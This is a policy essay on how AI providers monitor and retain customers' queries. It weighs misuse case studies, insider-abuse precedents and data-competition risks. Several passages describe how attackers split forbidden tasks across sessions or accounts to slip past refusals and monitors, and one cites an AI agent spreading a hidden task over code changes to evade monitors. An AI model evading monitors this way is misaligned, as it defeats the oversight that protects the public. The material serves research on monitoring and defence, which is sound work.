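American law requires providers to report child abuse images they learn of, but explicitly exempts them from any duty to search for such images. One reason is that courts may treat a company that searches on the government's orders as the government's agent, and apply the constitutional limits on police searches. A law that required AI providers to scan for weapons research could run into the same problem.

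These laws cover what providers should detect in much more detail than what they may do with the queries they read in the process. Legislators could require detection and limit other uses of the queries in one statute, as Congress did when it let carriers use customer records to fight fraud but restricted their use for marketing.

### Where the telephone comparison breaks down

A telephone company can connect a call without understanding what is said. AT&T could detect blue boxes by machine from the tones they emitted, and it had to justify any listening beyond that. An AI provider has to process the content of a query to provide the service, and the evidence of misuse is usually in that content too, so a rule that allowed only "necessary" monitoring might permit almost everything Anthropic does now.

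If Congress copied the telephone exception, it would also protect the wrong interests, because the exception covers the provider's own rights and property. Anthropic could search for distillation by a rival, which harms its own property, but the exception was not written to let carriers listen for crimes against other people, such as an attack on a hospital planned with Claude. Legislators would have to name the dangers that justify a search, and a broad list, such as "any serious crime", could turn providers into general investigators.

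Rules on use carry over to AI better than rules on listening. A ban on using customers' queries for marketing or product planning can apply whether or not the provider has to read them, and it would still allow searches for attackers. But the searchable record would remain, and an intruder could steal it or a court could demand it.

Critics also object that fixed rules would lag behind attackers. The restriction on random monitoring still applies only to voice, although people now type much of what they once said on the telephone. A statute that let providers keep logs for only seven days would be hard to change if investigators found that most attacks took three weeks. Congress could instead set the permitted purposes and let a regulator adjust the retention period, but attackers could change their methods within days, and providers would still have to wait for the regulator.

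Enforcement is the most damaging part of the comparison. Reports about the sale of phone locations appeared in 2018, the penalties came in 2024, and the carriers were still contesting them in 2026. AT&T's $57 million penalty equaled about four hours of its 2024 revenue. Outsiders could at least discover that breach by buying the data, but they can't see a manager at an AI company searching the logs, just as they couldn't see Greenstar at AT&T.

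A law would need independent auditors as well as penalties. An auditor could compare the provider's access records with the purposes the law allows, and report violations without publishing the provider's rules for detecting misuse. Customers would still have to trust that the records were complete, but the provider could no longer widen the permitted purposes by changing its terms.

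## How much misuse does monitoring catch?

An auditor could confirm that a provider searches its logs only for permitted purposes, but not that the searches find enough misuse to justify keeping the logs. Most public evidence on whether they do comes from providers' own reports about people they have caught. These reports leave little doubt that providers find serious crimes. It is less clear whether the providers needed stored logs to find them, because they rarely explain what first drew their attention to an account.

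### Spies and extortionists

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, covers about 40 cases from the nine months to August. One case involves a Russian-speaking espionage group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006. The group's activity matches public reports on Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western governments link to Russian intelligence.

The group used Claude to help break into email accounts, write malicious software and sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When a security product began to detect the software, AI agents rewrote it until it was no longer detected. Anthropic identified more than 20 targets, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and found that the group had copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components. Anthropic does not say when the operation began, but one task, taking apart a stolen vision system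 for drones, lasted several days. Anthropic disrupted the operation, used the case to improve its safeguards and shared intelligence where it thought appropriate.

Anthropic had to look across many requests to connect 20 targets to one group, but it may not have needed to do that to notice the group. The hackers also had Claude run commands on victims' computers and collect passwords, and a check on single requests could have caught some of that.

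The second case, GTG-50014, involves suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals companies' data and demands money not to publish it. During several break-ins, the suspected affiliates also took the victims' AI keys, and they used one for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Anthropic banned the accounts and contacted victims, governments and other companies.

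A sudden change in the key's metadata might have revealed the theft, but Anthropic does not explain which evidence it used. A search of the first few days of logs might also have exposed the theft, so the fact that it lasted three weeks does not prove that a provider needs three weeks of logs.

The affiliates also worked faster than most log searches. In one breach, they went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. A nightly log search would have found that attack only after it had succeeded, though in time to warn the next victim.

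Another hacker in the same report ran a month-long campaign against European political groups using only stolen keys, and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. The hacker switched between keys so that the requests blended in with those of the rightful owners. At the time, Anthropic usually kept business customers' logs for 30 days, but having logs evidently did not guarantee that anyone would spot the campaign quickly.

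### Requests that look harmless

Stored logs should matter most when no single request looks wrong. The best example in Anthropic's report is a Chinese app studio that ran more than 20 dating apps. The studio advertised its service as fully human, but Claude ran about three-quarters of the profiles. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these Claude profiles talked to at least 25,000 people, who paid to keep the conversations going.

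Each exchange read like ordinary role-play and showed neither the payments nor the deception, so even a perfect check on single exchanges would have let most of them through. But the additional evidence could come from how accounts behave rather than from stored text. Most of the studio's accounts belonged to networks that resell access to Claude, and Anthropic often detects such networks from this behavior. Anthropic banned the accounts and alerted Apple, Google and other AI companies.

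In an Iranian case, a hacker used free accounts in 16 separate organisations. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but its safeguards worked less consistently once the hacker broke the projects into ordinary web-development tasks and spread them over smaller sessions. Anthropic doesn't give a refusal rate for the divided requests, so the size of the difference is unknown.

A weapons group in Yemen used the same tactic to get help with guidance software for rockets. The safeguards blocked many of its requests, but not all. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic found the group only after Claude had written some of the software.

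OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes two requests that were far more informative together than apart. In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister. The model refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign.

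From the refusal alone, the safeguard might have seemed to work. The later request let OpenAI see that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT and match hashtags in the progress report to real posts. OpenAI banned the account. This evidence came from a chat product that stores conversations anyway, so it suggests that records are useful but doesn't show that providers need to keep records of business customers' requests.

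Real-time checks and stored text can work together, as a biology case shows. In May 2026 one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could have made a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous. Investigators then found that such requests normally came through a platform serving dozens of scientists in countries where Anthropic does not sell its models. The platform used a zero data retention (ZDR) service to hide the requests' content, but its developers also used Claude through accounts outside that service. Text from those accounts, in which the developers described the scientists as customers who disliked having requests blocked, helped explain the blocked request.

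Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls "adversarial state institutions". It found about 35 research efforts, some of which could have helped a weapons programme. A real-time check could not have produced that list. Most of the 35 were ordinary civilian science, so the search exposed the work of many researchers who had done nothing dangerous.

### Rechecking 133 million exchanges

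A fault in Anthropic's biology filters lasted eleven months and left about 133 million contractor exchanges without filter results. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes how the company checked the transcripts afterwards, which is stronger evidence for the value of storing text.

Claude Sonnet 5 went through every message people sent in that time and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same system, and 378 came from exercises in which people tried to defeat the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and cleared them. They also read 30 randomly chosen transcripts from the exercises, and across both groups noted only a handful of conversations with both harmless and harmful uses.

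That result is reassuring, but it has one weak point. Anthropic concedes that a malicious person could probably have got a job testing the safeguards at one of its vendors, and that person's transcripts would have looked like part of an exercise. If one of the 378 transcripts had come from an impostor, a random sample of 30 would have had about an 8% chance of including it. If five had, the chance of including at least one would have been only about 34%.

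The check also depended on Sonnet 5 recognising dangerous biology, since staff did not read the transcripts it did not flag. The episode is a reason to be less confident in monitoring generally, because a major safeguard was off for almost a year before anyone noticed. Anthropic now thinks it more likely that it has other faults of this kind.

### Experiments with divided attacks

Providers choose which cases to publish, so experiments are a useful check on their claims. In a decomposition attack, the attacker splits a forbidden task into questions that each seem acceptable and combines the answers. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) found that this worked better than the leading jailbreaks, at least when the attacker could also use a weaker model. The researchers built a monitor that looked for clusters of harmful questions across separate conversations. It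 reduced misuse, but decomposition attacks could still often get past it.

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) tests a harder case, where a provider serves tens of thousands of users and an attacker can open as many accounts as needed. An ordinary monitor reads each request with the conversation so far and scores it from 0 to 1 for suspicion. This works well when all the misuse is in one conversation, but here the attacker uses each account to request only one innocent-looking part of a hacking task. The paper reports that a monitor with a memory of earlier activity can catch attacks split this way.

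Storing more text is not enough by itself. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) cites an experiment in which an AI agent hid a task by spreading it over several proposed changes to a program. Monitors that were just given more of the history missed it, and the one that caught it kept a running tally of suspicious signs.

Monitoring also has a limit that better software cannot remove. The experiment in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) uses a monitor that groups similar conversations from different accounts and reports suspicious groups. The requests are the same in both versions of the experiment, which differ only in whether the account holders are strangers or partners who share their answers.

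The monitor receives identical text in both versions, so it gives the same result for both and either misses the partners or wrongly flags the strangers. To tell them apart, the provider needs information from outside the requests, such as payment details or identity checks. Keeping the requests for longer would not help catch an attacker who leaves no such traces.

### Eleven million bans

Case studies cover a tiny fraction of the accounts that providers close. From January to June 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The January edition gives 1.45 million bans for the previous six months, so the number rose almost eightfold.

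The totals are a poor measure of serious misuse. Anthropic can ban an account for any breach of its terms, including using Claude from a country where the company does not offer it. Fraudsters also open accounts in bulk, sometimes to copy the model's abilities, so one operation can add thousands of bans. By contrast, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts just over 40 networks that the company had disrupted and reported since February 2024.

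About 11% of appeals succeeded, but this doesn't measure the share of bans that were mistakes. Anthropic received only about 3.5 appeals for every 100 bans, and the people who appealed were probably not typical of those banned. A business that has lost its account by mistake has a strong reason to appeal, while a student may just switch to another chatbot. A spammer may appeal every ban because they have nothing to lose by trying. The staff who decide appeals also wrongly grant some and wrongly reject others.

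The 42,000 overturned bans equal 0.37% of all bans in the period. If the reversals were correct, at least about that many bans were mistaken, allowing for some appeals against earlier bans. If only one wrongly banned user in ten appealed and won, there were 420,000 mistaken bans, or 3.7% of the total. Appeal figures cannot measure how many abusers kept their accounts.

### Looking for 100 people among 10 million

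Serious abusers are so rare that even a very accurate detector mostly flags innocent people. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 100 belong to serious abusers. Its detector catches 99% of the abusers and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else:

abusers flagged: 100 × 0.99 = 99

others flagged: 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

Fewer than one flag in 100 is correct, so a person has to review the flags before the provider suspends anyone. At ten minutes each, one reviewer would need about 42 working weeks to get through the 10,099 flags. Ten minutes might be enough to clear a chemistry student, but reviewing a spy's requests over several weeks would take longer.

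Reviewers make mistakes too. If they clear 99% of the honest customers they review and confirm 95% of the abusers, the provider will ban about 94 abusers and 100 honest customers. More than half of its bans will be wrong, even though the detector and the reviewers both seem very accurate. The reviewers will also have read the work of about 10,000 people who had done nothing wrong.

A second automated filter can reduce how much people have to read, but it may discard real misuse. Anthropic uses one to monitor its internal AI agents. According to thezvi, it cut false flags about 185-fold but in two cases discarded most of the true ones. The table applies a similar filter to the example and assumes that it loses half of the abusers.

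| | Abusers flagged | Others flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector in the example | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |
| Detector with a tenth of the false flags | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Detector in the example, plus a second filter | 50 | 54 | 48% |
| Detector in the example, with 10,000 abusers | 9,900 | 9,990 | 50% |

For half of its flags to be correct, the detector would have to flag only one honest account in 100,000, without missing any more abusers. The catch rate therefore means little unless the provider also gives the rate of false flags. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* treats the catch rate at a fixed rate of false flags as a key measure of a monitor. Anthropic's threat report gives neither rate.

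The last row of the table shows why automatic bans can work tolerably well against common abuses such as spam but fail against rare ones. Some rare crimes, however, are easy to recognise. Of the 15,079 reports of child abuse material that Anthropic made in the first half of 2026, 12,614 came from matching uploaded files against known images. That method checks one file at a time and needs no record of the customer's earlier requests.

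### The cases nobody counts

A provider can report only the misuse it knows about. Two of the nine influence campaigns in Anthropic's threat report came to light after outside tips, one from investigators who track the Russian mercenary group Wagner and one from OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), the company began investigating a Cambodian fraud network after a lead from WhatsApp. Stored conversations help in such cases because the provider can look up what the tip describes. The two-in-nine figure doesn't show what share of campaigns monitoring misses, because it leaves out any that neither the provider nor an outsider noticed.

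Apart from one case of model copying, Anthropic reported no misuse of Fable and Mythos, the models covered by the June storage rule. The rule and the stronger filters may have deterred attackers. Attackers also may not have needed these models yet, or Anthropic may have missed their misuse. Fable 5 had been on sale for less than three months when the reporting period ended.

A provider could estimate its miss rate by hiring people to run mock campaigns without warning the monitoring staff. If the staff caught 12 out of 20, the catch rate would be about 60%, though with so few trials the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 80%. The provider could then repeat the search with seven days of logs instead of 30, and with none. Comparing the results would give a much more direct measure of what storing logs adds than a list of successful investigations can.

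### Abusers who go elsewhere

Abusers can also move to open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone with suitable hardware to run. When people run a model themselves, no provider sees their queries. According to OpenAI, the Chinese user whom ChatGPT refused described operations that relied on locally run models such as DeepSeek and Qwen. The biology platform used a competitor's more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse.

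How much this matters depends on how capable the alternative models are. The blogger at ai.rud.is considers GLM 5.3, a freely available Chinese model, as capable as Mythos 5. If that is right, a hacker loses little by switching to it. A weaker model would help an abuser less. In one of Anthropic's cases, real-time classifiers confined a bird flu researcher to the company's weakest models. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with them over several weeks, but Anthropic judged that most of the help was clerical.

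Some abusers stay with a monitored service even when switching seems easy. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two Chinese operations that used ChatGPT to attack American technology policy, although China has capable models of its own. OpenAI could not determine why. Habit or convenience may keep some abusers where a provider can see them, at least until it bans them.

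The harm that a ban prevents is even harder to estimate. Before Anthropic stopped it, one network had published at least 8,913 articles on fake news sites, most of which had attracted little attention. The network might have found an audience later, but influence campaigns often fail even when no AI company intervenes. The Takaichi campaign, for example, went ahead, and the videos OpenAI found had single-digit views.

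Other bans came too late or failed to keep the user out. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. Anthropic banned the account, but the system was already in use and ran on local models, so the ban stopped only further work on it with Claude. The operator of the biology platform returned within days of being banned, and Anthropic could see this because the operator came back to Claude. Anthropic usually cannot see what banned users do if they switch to a model on their own machines.

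## Have insiders and intruders abused this kind of access?

The stored queries that help Anthropic trace spies and extortionists would also be worth stealing. An employee could misuse their access to them, or a hacker could break in. AI companies have held such records for only a few years, so much of the evidence of such abuse comes from telephone and search companies, which have long had access to their customers' calls and messages.

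### The Google engineer who read teenagers' accounts

David Barksdale, a 27-year-old site reliability engineer at Google, helped keep its services running. He could open customers' Gmail messages, Google chat conversations and call records from Google Voice, an internet phone service. According to The Independent's *Google engineer fired for snooping on emails*, parents and children complained that he had used this access to harass four minors he knew through a computer club in Seattle. He allegedly searched a 15-year-old boy's accounts for the name and phone number of the boy's girlfriend, then taunted him with threats to call her. When somebody blocked him on the chat service, he allegedly unblocked himself.

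Chen (2010) reported in *Gawker* that the spying had gone on for months before anyone told Google. The company dismissed Barksdale in July 2010 and confirmed the dismissal in September, after Chen's story appeared. Google declined to confirm the details, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google fires employee for snooping on users*. It admitted dismissing one other employee for a similar breach but would not say how many of its 20,000 staff could open customers' accounts.

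Google already limited this access to people it trusted, including Barksdale, but it evidently had no effective check on which accounts he opened or why. It increased its security audits afterwards, according to The Register's *Google dismisses engineer who violated privacy policy*. Barksdale was unusually easy to catch because he boasted of his access and taunted a victim with what he had found. If he had kept quiet, the teenagers would not have known to complain.

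### Bribes at AT&T's call centres

Call-centre workers need access to customers' records to do their jobs, and criminals have paid some of them for information from those records. Between November 2013 and April 2014, three workers at an AT&T call centre in Mexico sold customers' names and partial social security numbers to outsiders. The buyers used these to request unlocking codes for phones, many of them probably stolen. The FCC found that the three workers had opened more than 68,000 accounts over those 168 days.

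That is about 135 accounts a day each, including weekends. Comparing the accounts they opened with the calls they answered should have exposed them within a week or two. The FCC's investigation then found similar abuse in Colombia and the Philippines, which brought the total to almost 280,000 accounts. In 2015 AT&T agreed to pay $25 million, notify the customers, appoint a compliance manager and report regularly to the FCC.

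Another scheme, at an AT&T call centre near Seattle, shows how a bribed employee can let in an intruder. In 2012, Muhammad Fahd began paying workers there to unlock phones for ineligible people. When AT&T changed its unlocking system, he had workers install malicious software on the company's computers so he could unlock phones from abroad. The scheme unlocked about 1.9 million phones, and an American court sentenced Fahd to 12 years in prison in 2021.

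### The Athens taps

In 2004 and 2005, unknown people used equipment intended for the police to tap about 100 mobile phones in Greece. Prevelakis and Spinellis reconstructed the operation in *The Athens Affair* from parliamentary testimony and technical records. Vodafone Greece's telephone switches, made by the Swedish company Ericsson, could run two programs for court-ordered wiretaps. One copied a conversation onto another line. The other let staff enter each court order, which created a list that an auditor could compare with the active taps. Vodafone had received the copying program in a routine upgrade in 2003 but had not bought the program for entering court orders.

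In August 2004, days before the Athens Olympics opened, the intruders installed their own software on three of Vodafone's switches, and in October they installed it on a fourth. The software, equivalent to about 6,500 lines of code, started the copying program directly and sent the calls to a group of mobile phones that the intruders controlled. It kept the tapped numbers in a hidden area of memory and apparently left itself off the list of running programs. If the intruders typed six spaces after a harmless command, the switch stopped logging their commands, and the alarm that should have reported this did not go off.

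The targets included the prime minister and his wife, several ministers, peace activists and an employee of the American embassy. Nobody noticed until 24 January 2005, when the intruders updated their software and accidentally blocked some text messages from another network. Ericsson investigated the fault and found the software in stored copies of a switch's memory.

Vodafone then lost much of the evidence. Its chief executive ordered staff to remove the software, so investigators missed the chance to locate the receiving phones while they were still in use. Prevelakis and Spinellis think the removal warned the eavesdroppers, although their timeline shows no calls from those phones after 4 March, the day Ericsson alerted Vodafone. The switches kept their command logs for only five days, to leave room for billing data. During the investigation, Vodafone wiped the access logs on two servers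 while upgrading them and destroyed one exchange's visitor books under a six-month retention rule.

Those books mattered because the last person to access the switch before the text messages failed had been given a visitor's badge. Investigators could not determine whether anyone inside the company had helped. Vodafone later bought the missing software, and in December 2006 Greece's communications privacy authority fined the company €76 million.

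### Salt Typhoon and the lists of wiretaps

Salt Typhoon is a hacking group that American officials link to the Chinese government. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that the group broke into at least nine large American telecommunications and broadband companies, including AT&T and Verizon. In a joint statement in November 2024, the FBI and CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, said the hackers had stolen customers' call records and compromised the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. The agencies said the hackers had also copied some information that was subject to court-ordered requests from law enforcement.

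An FBI official said in Nextgov's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024) that the systems that handle wiretap requests were only one of several targets. The carriers would have had plenty worth stealing even without those systems.

According to The Record, the FBI and CISA began investigating in late spring 2024 and in December thought the hackers probably still had access to some networks. T-Mobile did better than most carriers because it detected the intrusion early. After months of searching, its security chief and three colleagues cut the cable of a compromised machine in a data centre near Seattle, as SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026) recounts.

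A report that CISA commissioned in 2022 warned the government of "major structural vulnerabilities" in American telephone networks, but the agency kept it from the public for four years. Senator Ron Wyden argues that publishing it earlier would have given Congress time to require security standards and prevent the hacks. His claim is hard to verify. Former officials told Gallagher that the hackers used one weakness described in the report for early reconnaissance, but did not use it to break into the networks.

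CISA (2024) and its partners published guidance to help carriers monitor and harden their networks. In August 2025, CISA (2025) issued an advisory that drew on investigations in several countries. In January 2025, the FCC had ruled that a law requiring carriers to make wiretaps possible also required them to secure their networks. tlp.law's *FCC Releases Adopted Order on Reconsideration Rescinding the CALEA Declaratory Ruling* (2025) notes that the ruling suggested carriers could be breaking the law if they neglected certain security practices. The commission revoked the ruling that November by two votes to one, according to TechSpot. The FCC (2025) called it unlawful and ineffective, and argued that carriers had already strengthened their security.

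Google may have suffered a similar theft in 2009. The Japan Times (2013), citing current and former officials, reported that Chinese hackers had accessed a database containing years of information about American surveillance orders, apparently to find out which Chinese agents the FBI was watching. Dark Reading's *Google Aurora Hack Was Chinese Counterespionage Operation* reports that one official cautioned that the operation might have been meant to mislead American intelligence. But a Microsoft director said on the record that apparently the same attackers had tried and failed to get into Microsoft, and that they had been looking for accounts under wiretap orders. The report about Google is plausible, but the public evidence for it comes from unnamed officials.

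An AI provider keeps a comparable list of the accounts it has flagged and is investigating. A spy who stole it would learn whether their own accounts were on it, and so whether to stop, without reading anyone's queries.

### Which controls would have helped?

The table compares seven common safeguards with the four better-documented cases. Least access means that employees can open only what their jobs require.

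| Safeguard | Barksdale | AT&T's Mexican call centre | Athens | Salt Typhoon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least access | Partly: he had to repair systems but rarely needed to read messages | Yes, if workers could open only the caller's account | No: the intruders created their own access | Partly: a stolen login would reach fewer systems |
| Time-limited access with a stated reason | Yes, unless he invented a repair | Yes, if each access needed a matching call | No | Partly: a stolen login would expire sooner |
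| Two-person approval | Yes, unless a colleague helped him | Too slow for routine calls | No | Partly, for wiretap systems |
| Logs that staff cannot alter | Only if somebody checked them | Yes: the volume was conspicuous | Yes, on a separate machine | Would help to find the intruders |
| Notice to the customer | Yes | Yes | No: wiretaps are secret by design | No |
| Outside audit | Perhaps: four accounts are easy to miss | Yes | Yes, if the auditor examined the switch's memory | Only if carriers acted on the findings |
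| Short retention | Little: he could read current messages | No: a carrier needs its account records | No: the taps copied live calls | Partly: fewer old call records to steal |

Short retention is the least effective of the safeguards, although AI companies and their customers argue about it more than any other. Even if a provider deleted everything at midnight, an employee like Barksdale could still read messages during the day. Short retention helps most against an intruder who gets in once and copies everything, because it limits how much there is to copy.

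AI providers need to keep records of who opened customers' text for much longer than they keep the text itself. The Athens software ran for about seven months, so a log covering five days could not show who had installed it. A provider that deletes prompts after 30 days should still keep its access records for years, and those records need not contain any of the customer's text.

Two-person approval makes bribery much harder if software chooses the second person at random. Suppose a criminal has bribed three of a provider's 300 reviewers. When one of them asks to open a conversation, the chance that the approver is also corrupt is 2 in 299. On average, the reviewer would have to make about 150 bogus requests to reach one corrupt approver, and honest colleagues would see all the others. In a team of ten with two corrupt members, the chance is 1 in 9. A provider that keeps its review team very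 small to limit access therefore weakens this safeguard, unless approvers come from outside the team.

Notifying customers of access would have worked well against Barksdale and the bribed workers, because customers know whether they have asked for help. It works badly when the customer is the suspect. A provider investigating a possible extortionist could delay the notice until the case closes, as long as reviewers could not extend the delay themselves.

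### Break-ins and leaks at AI companies

The most informative evidence about AI companies comes from a test that HD Moore's research team at Dragos, a security company, ran from July to November 2026. The team sent about two million prompts to popular AI services. Each contained false secrets that existed nowhere else, such as passwords, web addresses and keys to Amazon cloud accounts. If anyone used one, the team would know which prompt it came from. Security researchers call such bait canary tokens.

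*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports breaches at three providers, stolen prompts and ignored zero-data-retention (ZDR) settings. According to *Dragos* (Cornelißen, 2026), the earliest breach dated from mid-July, and none of the three providers knew about the intruders until Dragos told them. Middlemen had also read prompts and passed them to companies that should never have received them. In response, OpenRouter, a service that directs customers' requests to many providers, removed three providers. It also stopped treating 125 endpoints, the addresses where software reaches a model, as eligible for ZDR.

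Some of the prompts from which the secrets were stolen had a zero data retention (ZDR) setting, according to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*. This setting instructs the company receiving a prompt not to keep it, but the company may ignore the instruction. Even if the company obeys, an intruder could still copy prompts as they arrive.

Dragos sells security products and benefits from alarming results, but OpenRouter took the findings seriously enough to drop suppliers. The test is also more likely to miss thefts than to report false ones. If a thief tries one in every 10,000 stolen keys, 100,000 bait prompts will produce about ten alarms. The test can't detect a spy who reads the prompts for information but never tries a key.

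Other leaks needed no skilled attacker. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews found exposed storage belonging to 302.ai, which sells access to many companies' models. The storage held 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs with personal information (*AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files*, Tech Times UK, 2026). *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (Abdullahi, 2026) also lists business documents among the files. Cybernews did not confirm any malicious access.

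The following month Fireworks AI, which runs models for other businesses, disclosed its second security incident. *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that the incident exposed customer data and some chats from the AI assistant in Notion, a note-taking app. Many of the people who wrote those chats had probably never heard of Fireworks. A company that moves to a smaller provider to avoid Anthropic's 30-day rule may therefore increase its risk if the new provider or one of its suppliers has weaker security.

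Some users exposed their own chats by accident. In August 2025, conversations that people had shared from Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, appeared in Google's search results. Grok's share button carried no warning that chats could become public, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI had recently ended a similar feature in ChatGPT, and Meta's AI app had published shared chats to a public feed. Better control over staff access would not have prevented these design failures.

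### What contractors and staff have done

Companies also pay people to read chats. In August 2025, four contract workers who reviewed conversations with Meta's chatbot said they had seen users' real names, phone numbers and email addresses (Fortune, 2025). Two had seen selfies, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Contractors at Meta Could See Users’ Personal Data, Including Selfies*. All four were doing the job they were hired for, so this was not insider abuse. But they came through two outside companies, Outlier and Alignerr, and a briber would find it easier to approach a large, changing pool of contractors than a few approved employees.

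In April 2026 an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few workers at its data-labelling suppliers had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key. They used it to run models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. The route stayed open for several weeks, according to The Next Web, and Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. The case shows that insiders will exploit a gap, but because the workers did not reach customer data, it provides little evidence of how well Anthropic protects its customers' logs.

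Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI cuts ties with three staff over sensitive information* that OpenAI parted with three employees in autumn 2026 for allegedly sharing sensitive details with an outside group that tests AI. Two were safety researchers. The dispute concerned the company's own information, and many people would regard sharing that very differently from reading a customer's files.

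None of these cases involves an employee of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google reading customers' prompts for private reasons. Barksdale's case became public two months after Google dismissed him, and only because a journalist found out.

### What outside auditors can confirm

Anthropic's written rules for its most capable models cover most of the safeguards in the table, although its help article does not mention a second approver. OpenAI and Google make less detailed public promises.

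OpenAI and Anthropic both have SOC 2 Type 2 reports, for which an accounting firm tests a sample of a company's security controls over several months. The firm can confirm, for example, that the company removed former employees' access on time. But the company's management describes the controls that the auditor tests, and companies usually show the full report only to customers who agree to keep it confidential. The public therefore cannot learn from a certificate on a website whether an auditor tried to open a stored conversation without approval or delete an entry from the reviewers' log.

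The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to represent the public interest in Anthropic's governance, can demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports. The Next Web noted in August 2026 that the Trust had not done so. Such an audit would have to test who can read customers' prompts, as well as cover the dangers of the models.

Anthropic's record shows why this would be worth doing. When it published its first risk report in February 2026, its biology filters had been off for contractors' traffic for about nine months. It later admitted that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The setting that turned off the filters had also turned off their logs. If a similar fault stopped the access log from recording, a promise that nobody can alter the log would not help. An auditor could test for this by opening a planted conversation and checking whether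 the log records the access.

### How far the precedents carry over

A call centre needs many people to open customers' records every day, but an AI provider can use software to do most of the searching for misuse and pass a few cases to a small team. The AT&T case therefore probably overstates the risk of bribery at a provider that restricts staff access to its logs. It is a better guide to the risk at companies that hire many contractors to read chats.

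A single abuse could do more damage, because stored prompts are easy to search. The Athens eavesdroppers had to choose phone numbers and listen to the calls, whereas an insider with a month of prompts could ask a model to find and summarise every planned takeover. A log of only the conversations a person opened would miss most of this, so logs should also record search terms and how many conversations each search covered.

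The Athens case also shows a risk of customer-hosted monitoring. Vodafone's switches already contained a program that could copy any call, so the intruders only had to take control of it. An attacker who altered Anthropic's or OpenAI's monitoring software could likewise read many firms' prompts without breaking into any of them. Customers would be better placed than Vodafone was, because the attacker would not control their cloud service's audit log, but they would still have to check that log.

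These cases don't show how common abuse is. Google admitted to dismissing two of its 20,000 employees, but if it caught only one offender in 20, there were about 40. The way cases came to light suggests that companies miss a lot of abuse. Teenagers and their parents exposed Barksdale, a botched update exposed the Athens taps, and Dragos had to tell three AI providers about their own intruders. T-Mobile is the main exception. A provider could get a better estimate by planting false but tempting conversations in its logs, such as a celebrity's medical questions, and counting how many staff open them without a reason and how many of those its own checks catch.

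## Will providers use customer data to compete?

Access controls may deter a curious reviewer from reading a customer's takeover plans, but the provider's management could decide to learn from customers' queries and sell competing products.

### Replacement through knowledge acquisition

Dinneen and Vagle warn of "replacement through knowledge acquisition", in which a lab learns from the way a business uses its models, then builds a competing product. The same knowledge improves the lab's models, which makes other customers more dependent on them and gives the lab more to learn from. Software, law and finance are the most exposed industries because their queries contain much of what the firms sell, such as code, legal strategy and investment ideas. Manufacturers could be next if they license AI-controlled robots that record how their factories work.

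Dinneen and Vagle say it is "unclear whether or to what extent" any lab uses customer data to compete. Their case rests mainly on incentives. Investors have valued the labs on the assumption of very fast growth, and selling access to models may not be enough to sustain it. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) cites a J.P. Morgan estimate that AI products must bring in $650 billion a year to give investors a 10% return on a projected $5 trillion of spending. It argues that as rival models become more alike, profits move to the applications built on them, which many of the labs' customers sell.

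The labs also want specialist knowledge to improve their models. The Information's *Why Biotech and Banks Fear Handing Anthropic Their Data* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI need more data from companies in finance, biotech and energy to develop superhuman AI in those fields, but that many companies don't trust them with it.

Microsoft's Satya Nadella thinks customers' corrections are especially valuable, because each one supplies knowledge the firm had and the model lacked. ITPro's *A company should be able to use a model* quotes him describing this know-how leaking "trace by trace, correction by correction". To prevent this, he recommends that companies keep their data in private cloud environments and switch freely between AI suppliers (Nolan, 2026, *Big Tech's top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much*), and Microsoft sells the products for doing both.

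### Open and hidden routes

A lab can ask customers for their data. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, a business that joins the Development Partner Program lets Anthropic train models on its content. Labs can also buy records. *Customer data for AI use* (Brown, 2026) cites Google's proposed $10 million purchase of business data from Spirit Airlines, including years of internal communications.

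The airline's data would come without information that identifies people, but Brown argues that this protects privacy more than know-how. Suppose a manufacturer gives an AI company 20 years of equipment-failure records with every name and serial number removed. A model trained on them could still learn which faults matter and how to recognise the early signs of a serious one.

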